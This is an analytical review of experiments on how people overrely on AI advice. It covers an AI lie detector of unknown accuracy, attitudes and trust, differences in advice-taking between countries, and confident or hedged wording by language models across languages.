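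A school deciding whether to offer an AI course needs to know how teaching AI literacy affects overreliance, but researchers who reweight a panel's results need only the overreliance rate at each level of literacy, whatever its cause. Those rates have to come from people like the target population. The students in Florida were all taking computing courses, so their ratings of AI literacy reflect differences among people with similar training. In the general public, people with low AI literacy may also have less schooling and no programming experience, so the relationship between literacy and overreliance could be quite different.

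## Prior expectations and reliance on an AI lie detector of unknown quality

Even people who know how AI works have to go by what they expect of it when they don't know how accurate a particular system is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this with an AI that guessed who was telling the truth in transcripts of a game show. Participants who didn't know that the AI was usually wrong did worse with it than on their own. Those who knew its accuracy followed it less and avoided this loss.

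### The game-show experiment

The researchers recruited 545 Americans on Prolific. Each read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person. Only the real one has to answer questions truthfully. In one episode, all three claimed to be a mountaineer, and one said Mount Whitney was 20,000 feet high, about 5,500 feet more than the others said.

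Participants guessed who the real person was (random guessing would be right one time in three). They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and decided whether to submit it or their own.

The AI's guesses came from a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The system was right on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose among these transcripts to create three advisers that were right on one, two or three out of five. About half the participants learned their adviser's accuracy. The others learned only that "an artificial intelligence (AI) system" had made guesses. Nobody found out during the task which guesses were right.

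Participants earned 75 cents for each first guess, whether or not it was right, and $3 if their final guess on a randomly drawn transcript was correct. They could earn up to $1 more for accurately judging how likely their guesses were to be right.

| Adviser's accuracy | Accuracy disclosed | First guesses correct | Switched to the AI's guess | Final guesses correct | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
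| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

The switch rates are shares of all decisions, including those where the AI agreed with the participant. In the last column, only the 4.6-point loss and the two gains of about 10 points are statistically significant.

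When participants were not told how accurate the adviser was, they followed the weak and the strong adviser to about the same extent. Always following the weak adviser would have given a score of 20%, about 10 points below the group's first guesses, and participants' scores fell by 46% of that difference. Always following the strong adviser would have raised scores by 22.6 points, and participants' scores rose by 46% of that amount. When the researchers disclosed the accuracy, these shares were 8% for the weak adviser and 42% for the strong one.

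### Did disclosure restore people's accuracy?

Participants with the weak adviser finished with almost the same accuracy whether they were told how weak it was (25.1%) or not (25.5%). Bhattacharya and colleagues describe accuracy as recovering once participants knew this, but the informed group did better only relative to its own first guesses, which were less accurate than the other group's. Both groups made those guesses before hearing about the AI, so the difference between their first guesses was probably due to chance.

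The two groups' changes differed by about 4 points, which is statistically significant (p = .028). However, the test treats each person's five decisions as independent, so the result is probably less certain than it seems. The evidence that disclosure reduced switching is stronger. In a regression that accounts for repeated decisions by the same person, disclosing the weak adviser's accuracy lowered switching by 8.7 points (p = .005).

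Strictly, a switch to the weak adviser's answer was overreliance only if the participant's first answer was correct. Participants who didn't know the adviser's accuracy switched 98 times and ended up with 21 fewer correct answers, so between 21 and 59 of the switches must have replaced a right guess with a wrong one. The others corrected a mistake or exchanged one wrong guess for another.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also found that people can do worse with poor AI advice than with none. In its experiments, participants could decline to answer questions, and most of the AI's advice was wrong. When no money was at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right.

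### How expectations replace information

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the results with a simple model of each decision:

1. The participant makes a guess and has some idea of how likely it is to be right.
2. The AI gives a different answer. If its accuracy is unknown, the participant estimates it from what they expect of AI.
3. The participant switches if this estimate is higher than their confidence in their own guess.
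4. Whether switching helps depends on the AI's actual accuracy, which played no part in the decision.

Someone who is 50% sure of their own guess and expects an AI lie detector to be right 60% of the time will switch to its answer when it disagrees with them, whether its actual accuracy is 20% or 60%. If they learn that its accuracy is 20%, they will keep their own guess. Learning that it is 60% won't change their choice, because they already expected that.

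To measure expectations, the researchers asked participants at the end how many of the AI's five guesses they thought were correct. Those who didn't know the accuracy answered 2.7 on average for the weak adviser, 2.8 for the medium one and 2.9 for the strong one. They overestimated the weak adviser by 1.7 guesses and the medium one by 0.8, but were about right on the strong one. As the model predicts, disclosing the accuracy significantly reduced switching only for the weak and medium advisers.

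Expectations also predicted who switched. Among participants who didn't know the accuracy, the switch rate was 4.35 percentage points higher for each additional AI guess they thought was correct, after controlling for confidence, transcript difficulty and the adviser.

The researchers conclude that excessive expectations "entirely" drove the undue reliance, but they did not estimate their share directly. Multiplying the overestimate by 4.35 gives a rough figure:

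| Adviser | Overestimate (guesses out of five) | Fall in switching expected from correcting it | Fall after disclosure, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (20%) | 1.70 | 7.4 points | 8.7 points |
| Medium (40%) | 0.82 | 3.6 points | 8.9 points |

By this calculation, expectations account for about 85% of the extra switching with the weak adviser and 40% with the medium one. The calculation assumes that expectations cause switching and that people fully believe the disclosed figure. Disclosure may also have made participants more cautious in general, for example by reminding them that the AI makes mistakes.

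The same figure implies that a pool of participants who expect AI to be right on four transcripts out of five would switch on about 9 more trials in every hundred than a pool who expect it to be right on two out of five. These extra switches would usually make answers worse with the weak adviser and better with the strong one.

Matching the two pools on demographics might not remove this difference. When Bhattacharya and colleagues also controlled for gender, age and education, the relationship between expectations and switching barely changed (4.17 points instead of 4.35).

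Participants' confidence in their own guesses limited how much they followed any adviser. On average, they rated their first guesses as about 62% likely to be right, but only 35% were. This overconfidence partly protected them from the weak adviser but also led them to underuse the strong one. Even those who knew that the strong adviser was right 60% of the time finished with only 46% correct.

### Asking about expectations before the task

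People who had just followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify their choices. To check this, the researchers asked additional groups, of about 30 people per condition, for their expectations before showing them the AI's guesses, and offered $1.50 for a correct estimate. These participants also expected about three correct guesses out of five, which did not differ significantly from the original answers.

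The averages suggest that timing did matter for the weak adviser. Participants who estimated its accuracy before seeing its guesses expected 3.33 correct, while those who estimated it afterward said 2.70, a difference of about three standard errors based on the published standard deviations. Seeing the AI's implausible guesses may have lowered people's opinion of it, even without feedback, but the payment could also have affected their answers.

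Asking participants for their expectations first also changed how often they switched. Those who stated an expectation, then learned that the weak adviser was right only 20% of the time, switched on 23.3% of trials, compared with 13.6% in the main experiment. Their accuracy fell by 6.7 points despite the disclosure. They may have wanted to act consistently with the expectation they had just stated. The result is uncertain because this group had only 30 people, but it makes disclosure look less reliable as a remedy.

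### Do general attitudes to AI predict reliance?

Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be on this task. Attitude scales measure views of AI in general, and someone may find AI sinister because they think it is very capable. A general attitude may therefore predict reliance less well than an expectation about the AI's accuracy on the task.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) counted responses to right and wrong advice separately, but measured attitudes only after the task. They showed 295 Prolific members 80 faces and asked whether each was real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction labeled as coming from either AI or humans, and half of the predictions were wrong. Participants in the AI group agreed with right predictions 76% of the time and with wrong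 ones 45% of the time. Participants did not answer before seeing the prediction, so these figures include faces they would have judged the same way without it.

The researchers measured attitudes with the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, a validated questionnaire that scores positive and negative views separately. In the AI group, people with fewer negative views had a lower d′, a measure of how well someone tells two things apart. The average d′ was 0.87, and it fell by 0.19 for each point towards less negative views on the five-point scale. The positive score had no significant effect.

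Pearson and colleagues interpret d′ as the ability to tell real faces from generated ones. But they define a "hit" as a correct answer when the prediction is right and a "false alarm" as an incorrect answer when the prediction is wrong. In both cases the participant has agreed with the prediction. By this definition,

d′ = z(share of right predictions followed) − z(share of wrong predictions followed)

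where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. The formula therefore measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong advice. Applied to the group's average rates, it gives 0.85, close to the reported 0.87.

If people's overall tendency to follow the AI stayed the same, a fall of 0.19 would mean they followed about 49% of wrong predictions instead of 45%, and 73% of right ones instead of 76%. Attitudes did not significantly predict the study's other measure, c, which by the same definitions captures this overall tendency. People who were less negative about AI seem to have been less selective about which predictions they followed, not more willing to follow the AI overall.

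The relationship was not significant in the group with human predictions. This doesn't prove that the relationship is specific to AI, because a result can be significant in one group and not in another even if the true effects are similar.

Other evidence on general attitudes is mixed:

- **Lower acceptance:** *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found eleven studies that measured attitudes before people used the AI. Those with negative attitudes were less likely to agree with its recommendations, but none of the studies tested whether attitudes affected performance.
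- **Greater benefit:** Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, cite an experiment in which people with more trust in automation gained more from AI help when comparing faces.
- **No relationship:** *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance.

The second result can be consistent with Pearson and colleagues' findings. Following an AI more often improves accuracy if the AI is right more often than its users, but an AI that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question gives them no useful information. Horowitz and Kahn's ambiguous sentiment coefficient doesn't settle the question, because their switch rate combined cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

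This also limits what we can infer from the attitude gaps between panels. Prolific members saw less threat from AI than a census-matched sample did, but that doesn't show they expected it to be more accurate. To compare expectations, researchers would have to ask both groups how often they think the AI will be right on the specific task.

### Feedback and repeated trials

People have less need of prior expectations once they can see how well an AI performs. A simple formula shows how this could work:

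updated expectation = (k × prior expectation + right answers seen) / (k + answers seen)

Here k is the number of observed answers that would carry as much weight as the prior expectation. Suppose k is 10, and one person expects an AI to be right 80% of the time and another expects 40%. If both see 20 answers, four of them right, their expectations fall to 40% and 27%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 13.

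Kokje and colleagues describe several face-matching experiments that suggest people learn from experience how much to rely on an AI. In one, participants found out after each trial whether they had been right, and repeated good advice made them rely on the AI more. In another, they adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy even though nobody told them what it was. Stated accuracy also matters, since participants who were given a higher accuracy figure for the same AI followed it more.

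These experiments show that reliance changes with experience, but not necessarily that prior attitudes lose their influence. To test whether they do, researchers would have to measure attitudes first and compare how well they predict reliance in early and late trials. If the influence of attitudes does fade, an experiment with feedback on every trial will understate how much attitudes affect reliance when people rarely learn whether the AI was right.

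### Trust reported after the task

Researchers often ask about trust at the end of an experiment, when participants' answers partly reflect what happened during it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), whether an adviser made errors explained about 12% of the variation in participants' general trust. Participants who notice errors have reason both to reject wrong advice and to report less trust, so trust can be correlated with overreliance even if everyone started with the same attitude.

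This could explain why, in Pitts and colleagues' pilot, only trust reported after the task was related to overreliance. But the question asked before the task was about AI in general, not the chatbot, and a study of 50 students could easily miss a modest relationship. Pearson and colleagues measured attitudes after 80 trials, which is a similar weakness, although participants received no feedback on those trials.

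Reported trust can also differ widely without a significant difference in behavior. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked Prolific members how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another participant. They rated ChatGPT 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ significantly (£25.8 after talking to ChatGPT and £28.3 after talking to a person). When ChatGPT and the human advisers suggested an amount, their average suggestions were almost the same, so trusting ChatGPT more gave participants little reason to donate differently.

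*Adjust for Trust* proposes measuring trust after each problem and using that rating to predict the next decision. The rating may help a system adapt to its user, but it reflects the earlier problems, so it doesn't measure the attitude the user brought to the experiment.

Trust ratings collected after the task are also unsuitable for reweighting a sample, because people in the target population haven't done the task. Researchers can instead measure prior attitudes in both the sample and the target population. Ideally, participants answer these questions in a separate survey some days before the experiment, so that the questions are less likely to influence their decisions.

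## Algorithm aversion and advice taking compared between countries

People may follow algorithms more readily in some countries than in others. In the title of *Is algorithm aversion WEIRD?* (2023), WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the countries where researchers have done most of their work on attitudes to AI. If algorithm aversion depends on something particular to those countries, results from American and European panels won't apply in India or China.

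Algorithm aversion might differ between countries because of uniqueness neglect, the worry that an algorithm will ignore a person's unique characteristics. In ten experiments published in 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people preferred medical care from a human to care from an equally competent AI, and that this worry could explain the preference. Individualistic societies value the needs of the individual over those of the group, so their members might mind uniqueness neglect more and be more averse to algorithms. That argument applies to advice about the participant's own health or finances, but not to counting crowds or identifying aircraft, which are more typical tasks in reliance experiments.

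Familiarity could also produce a difference between countries, because people who have used algorithms for years may be less wary of them. A gap caused by familiarity should shrink as AI use spreads, and so should not last as long as one caused by individualism.

### High-stakes decisions in India and OECD countries

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) compared 351 Prolific members from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, with 302 Mechanical Turk members from India. Of the OECD participants, 73% were in Europe. Everyone played the operator of a drone system that either rescued people or defended them against terrorists. They made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, in random order, and had 30 seconds for each. The human or AI gave some participants a recommendation, and for the others made the decision itself, which they could overrule.

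Each decision had three options, and participants had to weigh saving the most lives on average against the best chance of saving anyone. Neither aim is clearly right, so the experiment could measure reliance but not overreliance.

The table shows the human expert's score minus the AI's in each sample, calculated from the coefficients of the regressions without control variables. A positive number means the human expert scored higher.

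| Human expert minus AI | India | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the expert's capability | +0.24 points | −0.52 points |
| Trust in the expert's morality | +0.65 points | +0.63 points |
| Responsibility for the outcome (1–7) | +0.61 points | +1.70 points |
| Share of advice followed | +1 percentage point | 0 percentage points |

OECD participants considered the AI more capable than the human, and Indian participants leaned the other way. Both trusted the human more on moral grounds. Indian participants also held the AI much more responsible for the outcome than OECD participants did, by 1.89 points on the seven-point scale, and gave more responsibility to its programmers and sellers. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist society spread responsibility over everyone who contributed to a decision. (Their abstract states that Indians held both kinds of expert equally responsible,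 but the regression puts the human 0.61 points higher.)

None of this carried over to behavior. Participants in both samples followed the AI and the human at rates that did not differ significantly. The standard errors are about 2 percentage points, so differences of more than about 4 points are unlikely.

But the experts may have had little influence on anyone. The coefficients imply that participants followed about 54% of the advice in the OECD sample and 53% in the Indian one. Half the time the experts recommended the option with the best chance of saving someone, and half the time the one that would save the most lives on average. A participant who ignored the experts and always chose by the same criterion would therefore have matched 50% of the advice. Participants also didn't answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show how many changed their minds. If hardly anyone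 did, it had little chance of detecting a preference for either adviser. This experiment was modeled on an earlier one by the same group, in which participants did accept the AI's recommendations more often than the human's.

The two samples also differed in much more than country:

| | OECD (Prolific) | India (Mechanical Turk) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| Women | 57.5% | 23.8% |
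| Studied math | 36.1% | 81.1% |
| Affinity for technology | 4.23 | 4.74 |

Agrawal and colleagues found similar differences in trust after controlling for these characteristics. But statistical controls cannot separate the effect of country from the effect of recruitment platform, because every Indian participant came from Mechanical Turk and every OECD participant came from Prolific.

### Why a fair comparison needs an equally difficult task

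Even samples recruited in the same way can give a misleading result if the task is harder in one country. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) point to this problem in the only published comparison of advice taking between cultures that they knew of, a 2012 study by Mercier and colleagues. Mercier and colleagues expected Japanese students to compromise with an adviser more often than French students, because Japan is more collectivist. The Japanese students did follow advice more, but they adopted it completely rather than compromising.

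The questions included when the Empire State Building was finished and when Marilyn Monroe died. Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate than French students', which suggests that the Japanese students found the questions harder. People take more advice on hard questions, as Bogert and colleagues also found with crowd counting. The Japanese students may therefore have followed the advice because they didn't know the answers, regardless of how their culture views compromise.

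Schultze and Chen designed a task that needs no local knowledge. Participants play a meteorologist and estimate a region's annual rainfall from several slightly inaccurate measurements. An adviser offers an estimate based on the average of different but equally precise measurements, and participants know how many the adviser had. The regions have numbers instead of names because Chinese students might have known more about Asian cities than German students did.

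The task also has a known best answer to the question of how much advice to take:

ideal weight of advice = adviser's measurements / (adviser's measurements + participant's measurements)

If the participant and the adviser each have three measurements, the ideal weight on the advice is 0.5. If the adviser has six and the participant has three, it is 6/9, or 0.67.

Schultze and Chen gave the same 12 problems, with the same measurements and advice, to 149 students in Germany and 142 in China. Each side had either three or six measurements.

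| | Ideal | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Change when the adviser has six measurements instead of three | +0.17 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Change when the participant has six measurements instead of three | −0.17 | −0.04 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The Chinese students gave the advice 0.07 more weight than the German students did (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.11, calculated from the published standard deviations). The two groups overlapped a great deal. If the weights were normally distributed, a randomly chosen Chinese student would give the advice more weight than a randomly chosen German student about 62% of the time.

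The Chinese students most often averaged their own estimate with the advice, whereas the German students most often ignored the advice. Mercier and colleagues had expected this pattern but did not find it. The Chinese students might have averaged more because they were better at math, so Schultze and Chen checked how far each first estimate was from the mean of the participant's measurements. The typical distance was about the same in both countries (39 units in China and 38 in Germany).

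The Chinese students gave the advice more weight on average, which was closer to the ideal, but the German students responded more to the quality of the advice. Comparing only average reliance would not have revealed this difference in responsiveness.

With only two countries, it is also unclear which difference between the samples explains the result. Schultze and Chen chose the countries because they differ in individualism, but in psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework of cultural dimensions, Germany also scores higher on uncertainty avoidance, a dislike of ambiguous situations. People who dislike ambiguity may settle a disagreement by ignoring the other opinion. China scores higher on power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, so the Chinese students may have made more effort for the experimenter. The Chinese students were also five years younger on average (19.4 against 24.6),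 which could explain the result too.

### Taking more advice is not the same as less algorithm aversion

The rainfall study concerns advice in general. Schultze and Chen told participants that the adviser was a computer simulation designed to behave like an average participant, and the study included no human adviser for comparison. The results therefore don't show whether Chinese and German students would respond differently to an AI than to a person.

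To compare algorithm aversion, researchers need both kinds of advice in both countries:

difference in aversion = (human weight − AI weight in country A) − (human weight − AI weight in country B)

Suppose people in country A give human advice a weight of 0.50 and AI advice a weight of 0.44, while people in country B give human advice 0.43 and AI advice 0.37. People in A rely on AI more, but both groups give AI advice 0.06 less weight than human advice, so they are equally averse to algorithms. An experiment with only AI advice would make people in A look less averse.

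Such a comparison requires more data. If researchers kept the rainfall study's sample but randomly gave half the students in each country a human adviser, the standard error would double. The difference in aversion between the two countries would then have to be about 0.07 to reach statistical significance, which is as large as their gap in advice taking. Giving each participant both kinds of advice, as in the drone experiment, is usually more efficient.

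The cause of overreliance matters less when measuring how much people in country A overrely on AI. Someone who follows a wrong AI because they follow every adviser still acts on wrong advice. But the cause affects which remedy to choose, since warnings about algorithms would not address a general tendency to compromise.

### Results from more countries

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it can include far more countries than a single experiment. Schultze and Chen report that a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's individualism and the weight its participants gave to advice. But differences in the studies' tasks, advisers and payments could have hidden a cultural effect. The average weight ranges from less than 0.20 to almost 0.80 in published studies with German participants, and from 0.24 to 0.65 in those with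 Chinese participants. A difference of 0.07 between countries would be hard to detect with that much variation between studies.

Experiments that give everyone the same task avoid much of this variation. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports one in which 6,896 participants in 12 countries received moral advice from either a human or an AI. They generally trusted the human more, especially when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it judged an act by its consequences. They still moved their own judgments toward the AI's advice, particularly when it was deontological, meaning that it appealed to duties and rules. As in the drone experiment, people trusted the AI less but did not ignore it. Moral questions have no agreed correct answers, so these shifts can't count as overreliance either.

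Surveys with hypothetical choices give more uniform results across countries. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm as the decision-maker in ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority preferred the human in every country. Briefly describing the human's expertise increased that majority by only 3 percentage points. Participants received no advice, so their choices show preference rather than reliance.

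Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country aircraft experiment recorded what people did with AI advice, but its regression table omits the national baselines. Evidence that wrong AI advice misleads people more in one country than in another is therefore scarcer than the number of international studies suggests.

### The claim that thinking about God makes people accept AI

Researchers can usually think of a cultural explanation for a difference between countries once they have found one. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, a review, proposes that people in Asian and Western countries respond differently to robots because of history, religion and exposure to machines. Researchers have tested the religious explanation in an experiment, but the result didn't hold up when others repeated it.

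Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, argued that thinking about God makes people more willing to consider AI recommendations because it reminds them how small humans are. According to the abstract, quoted on the blog Living on the Real World, the evidence came from eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people, using recommendations on topics including food, mutual funds and dental procedures. They also used data on the use of robo-advisors, which are automated investment management services, among 53,563 people in 21 countries.

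Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely replicated the five original experiments that had run online and found no statistically significant effect of thinking about God on acceptance of AI. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed and gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four experiments. A correlation of 0.03 explains less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers.

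Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why the published effects failed to appear. The original researchers responded in Karataş and Cutright (2024), *Reply to Moore et al*, whose title names two possible moderators: how well participants followed the instructions and what they thought of AI beforehand. Prior attitudes differ between panels, so they could be a moderator. To test this, researchers would have to measure those attitudes and predict, before the experiment, who will show the effect.

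Without the experiments, the data from 21 countries can't show that religion affects the use of robo-advisors, because religious and secular countries also differ in income, banking and financial regulation, all of which could affect it. Even a successful experiment would not have shown that growing up in a religious society has the same effect as briefly thinking about God. Eight experiments and a large international data set supported the original claim. Most cultural explanations of reliance on AI have less support, including the suggestion that Chinese students average more because they are collectivists.

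### Different uses of rating scales

People with the same opinion can choose different numbers on a rating scale, and how they use the scale can vary by country. Schultze and Chen cite research in which participants from many Asian countries, though not Japan, gave more extreme confidence ratings than Westerners. In their own study, Chinese and German students both became more confident after receiving advice, with no significant difference between the two groups. The similarity may be real, or a one-point increase may have meant something different to each group.

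A simple model shows which comparisons are safe:

rating = a + b × opinion

Here a is a country's tendency to give high or low numbers, and b is how much of the scale its people use. If the same person rates a human and an AI, subtracting one rating from the other removes a:

human rating − AI rating = b × (opinion of human − opinion of AI)

Since b is positive, it can change the size of the difference but not its sign. In the drone experiment, OECD participants rated the AI as more capable than the human, while Indian participants rated the human as more capable. A difference in a or b could not produce that reversal. A difference in b could affect the size of the gaps in responsibility (0.61 in India and 1.70 in the OECD sample), but b would have to be almost three times as large in the OECD sample to account for the whole difference. This is unlikely because the gaps in moral trust were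 nearly equal.

Because the 1.89-point gap between the two samples' ratings of the AI's responsibility compares countries directly, a difference in how the samples use the rating scale could distort it. A general habit of giving high numbers should also have raised Indian participants' ratings of their own responsibility, but these were about the same as in the OECD sample.

Translation adds another source of error. Schultze and Chen wrote their instructions in German, then translated them into English and then into Chinese. They considered a misunderstanding unlikely because the text was short and the task simple. Words are more likely to change meaning in long questionnaires about trust. The language in which the AI gives its advice may separately affect reliance.

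Behavioral measures avoid the problem of rating scales, since a weight of advice of 0.5 means that a participant moved halfway toward the advice, whatever their country. But they still depend on how hard people find the task and how much the payment is worth to them.

### Schooling, income and who takes part

Patterns across countries may not hold for individuals, as findings on education show. *WEIRD institutions and consumers' perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* reports that people were less willing to trust AI in countries with higher education levels and average incomes. Yet the University of Queensland's *A survey of over 17,000 people* found that people with a university education trusted AI at work more than others did. It also found that people in Western countries were among the least trusting, while those in China, India, Brazil and South Africa trusted AI more.

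These findings are compatible, as two invented countries show:

| | Graduates who trust AI | Others who trust AI | Graduates' share of the population | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer country | 40% | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| Poorer country | 70% | 60% | 20% | 62% |

In both countries, graduates trust AI more than non-graduates do, but the country with more graduates has lower average trust. Comparing only the national averages would therefore give the wrong direction for the relationship between education and trust within each country.

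The sample can then change the size of the gap. If 80% of an online panel in the poorer country were graduates, its average would be 68% instead of 62%. If the richer country's panel matched its population, the gap would grow from 26 to 32 points without any change in opinion. Schultze and Chen warn that internet access depends more on income in some countries than in others. Their own task also requires a secondary education, which would exclude a larger share of the population in some countries. Both of their samples were university students, who may be more alike across the two countries than the general populations are, so the true difference between the populations could be larger than 0.07.

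People may also trust AI because they distrust the alternative. *WEIRD institutions and consumers' perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* suggests that people in countries with weak democratic institutions may prefer a precise algorithm to inconsistent or corrupt officials. That preference might not affect an experiment in which participants choose between the AI's advice and their own judgment. A survey about government decisions and an experiment about rainfall could therefore rank the same countries in opposite orders.

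Adding countries doesn't help if each sample is small. The 20-country study of statistical literacy by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues averaged about 96 people per country, which gives a percentage a margin of error of about 10 points even in a random sample. To compare countries, researchers would need to recruit larger samples in the same way everywhere and measure schooling and AI use in each country. They could then compare people in different countries who have similar schooling and use AI about equally often. If a gap in reliance disappeared, schooling and AI use would be more likely explanations than culture.

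## The language and cultural fit of what the AI writes

People in different countries usually read AI advice in different languages, so a gap in reliance between countries may partly come from the wording. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* by giving bilingual people the openings of AI answers in two languages. People who spoke both Japanese and English relied on the AI more when the openings were in Japanese.

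This wording signals how confident the AI is. "I'm certain it's" sounds confident, "I believe it is" moderately so, and "It could be" is a hedge, a phrase that weakens a claim. A reader who doesn't know the correct answer may have little else to judge the AI's answer by.

### The same person in two languages

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 Prolific members who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. All rated their own proficiency as advanced or better. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", appeared with the first words of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely". Participants then chose whether to use the AI's response or look the answer up later. The questions came from an earlier English-language experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable*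 (2024), which asked about obscure countries so that people would judge by the AI's wording instead of their own knowledge.

A bilingual person has the same AI literacy and attitudes in both halves of the test, so subtracting one half's result from the other's cancels them out. If the study had instead compared Japanese speakers with people who speak only English, the gap would have included any difference between the groups in AI literacy, attitudes or schooling.

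The order of the languages and the choice of questions for each were random, so neither practice nor difficulty favored one language on average. Impressions from the first half could still carry over to the second. *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment in which an AI's errors on one task made people delegate less to it on another, independent task. Rathi and colleagues' participants never saw an answer, so they couldn't learn about errors, but they may have grown used to how the AI talked, which would probably make the two languages look more alike than they are.

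Another possible explanation is that people trust an AI more in their first language. In a small study, *Learning Affects Trust* (2022), people who used voice assistants in their first language rated Alexa's correctness 4.03 out of 5, while those who used them in another language rated it 3.00. But if most of the bilingual participants had learned English second, this effect should have raised reliance in French and German too, and it didn't.

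### Confident wording and hedges

Participants used 66% of the confident answers in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Each person saw only five confident answers per language, so the Japanese figure comes from 225 choices and has a margin of error of at least 5 points.

The English figure pools all three groups, which partly undoes the advantage of testing the same people twice. If the Japanese speakers used 72% of confident answers in English, for example, the effect of language would be 7 points instead of 13. Reliance in French is 12 points below the pooled English figure, but when Rathi and colleagues compared the French speakers with themselves, French wording had roughly the same effect as English. The French speakers may have relied on the AI less in both languages. The same comparison for the Japanese speakers shows higher reliance in Japanese than in English,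 whether the wording was confident, moderate or hedged.

Hedges thus did less to discourage people from relying on answers in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues cite linguistic research showing that Japanese speakers routinely say "I think" or "maybe", while English speakers tend to sound moderately sure. If people hedge out of habit, a hedge is weak evidence that they are unsure. The table shows this with two invented languages. Speakers of each are sure of 100 answers and unsure of another 100.

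| | Hedging is rare | Hedging is common |
|---|---|---|
| Sure answers that speakers hedge | 10 | 50 |
| Unsure answers that speakers hedge | 80 | 98 |
| Hedged answers of which the speaker is sure | 10 of 90 (11%) | 50 of 148 (34%) |
| Confident answers of which the speaker is sure | 90 of 110 (82%) | 50 of 52 (96%) |

Listeners have good reason to rely more on both hedged and confident answers in a language where hedging is common, and the bilingual participants did so in Japanese. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern within English in *Rel-A.I*, where people relied less on a moderately confident answer from an AI that usually sounded very sure than on the same words from an AI that usually sounded unsure.

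These habits can mislead people when the speaker is an AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o partly followed Japanese custom, and 59% of its signals of how certain it was in Japanese were hedges. But its confident answers were wrong more often in Japanese (14.9%) than in English (11.3%). Its hedged answers were only slightly less accurate than its confident ones, so ignoring the hedges would have done readers little harm. For two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, how confident the wording sounded was practically unrelated to accuracy.

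The phrases themselves may also explain part of the difference. For each language, Rathi and colleagues asked Prolific members who reported advanced or better proficiency to rate how certain the phrases sounded. GPT-4o's most common hedges in Japanese were versions of "I think it's X", while in English they included "It could be X" and "It might be X". Some people may find "I think it's" more convincing than "It could be" in any language. Testing direct translations of the same phrases would show how much of the difference remains.

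### Separating people's reliance from the model's errors

To estimate how often people would act on confident wrong answers, Rathi and colleagues calculated an overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that people use × share of confident answers that are wrong

They measured the second share by giving the models 7,494 multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects in each language. The last three rows of the table show each language's figure divided by the English one.

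| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that people use | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that are wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Factor from people's reliance | 1 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| Factor from GPT-4o's errors | 1 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| Risk compared with English | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.57 |

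The risk in Japanese was 1.57 times the risk in English, and the model's errors contributed more to that ratio (1.32) than people's reliance did (1.19). In French and German, people relied on confident answers less than in English, but the risk was still higher because GPT-4o made more mistakes. The higher risk in French is therefore not evidence that French speakers are more gullible than English speakers.

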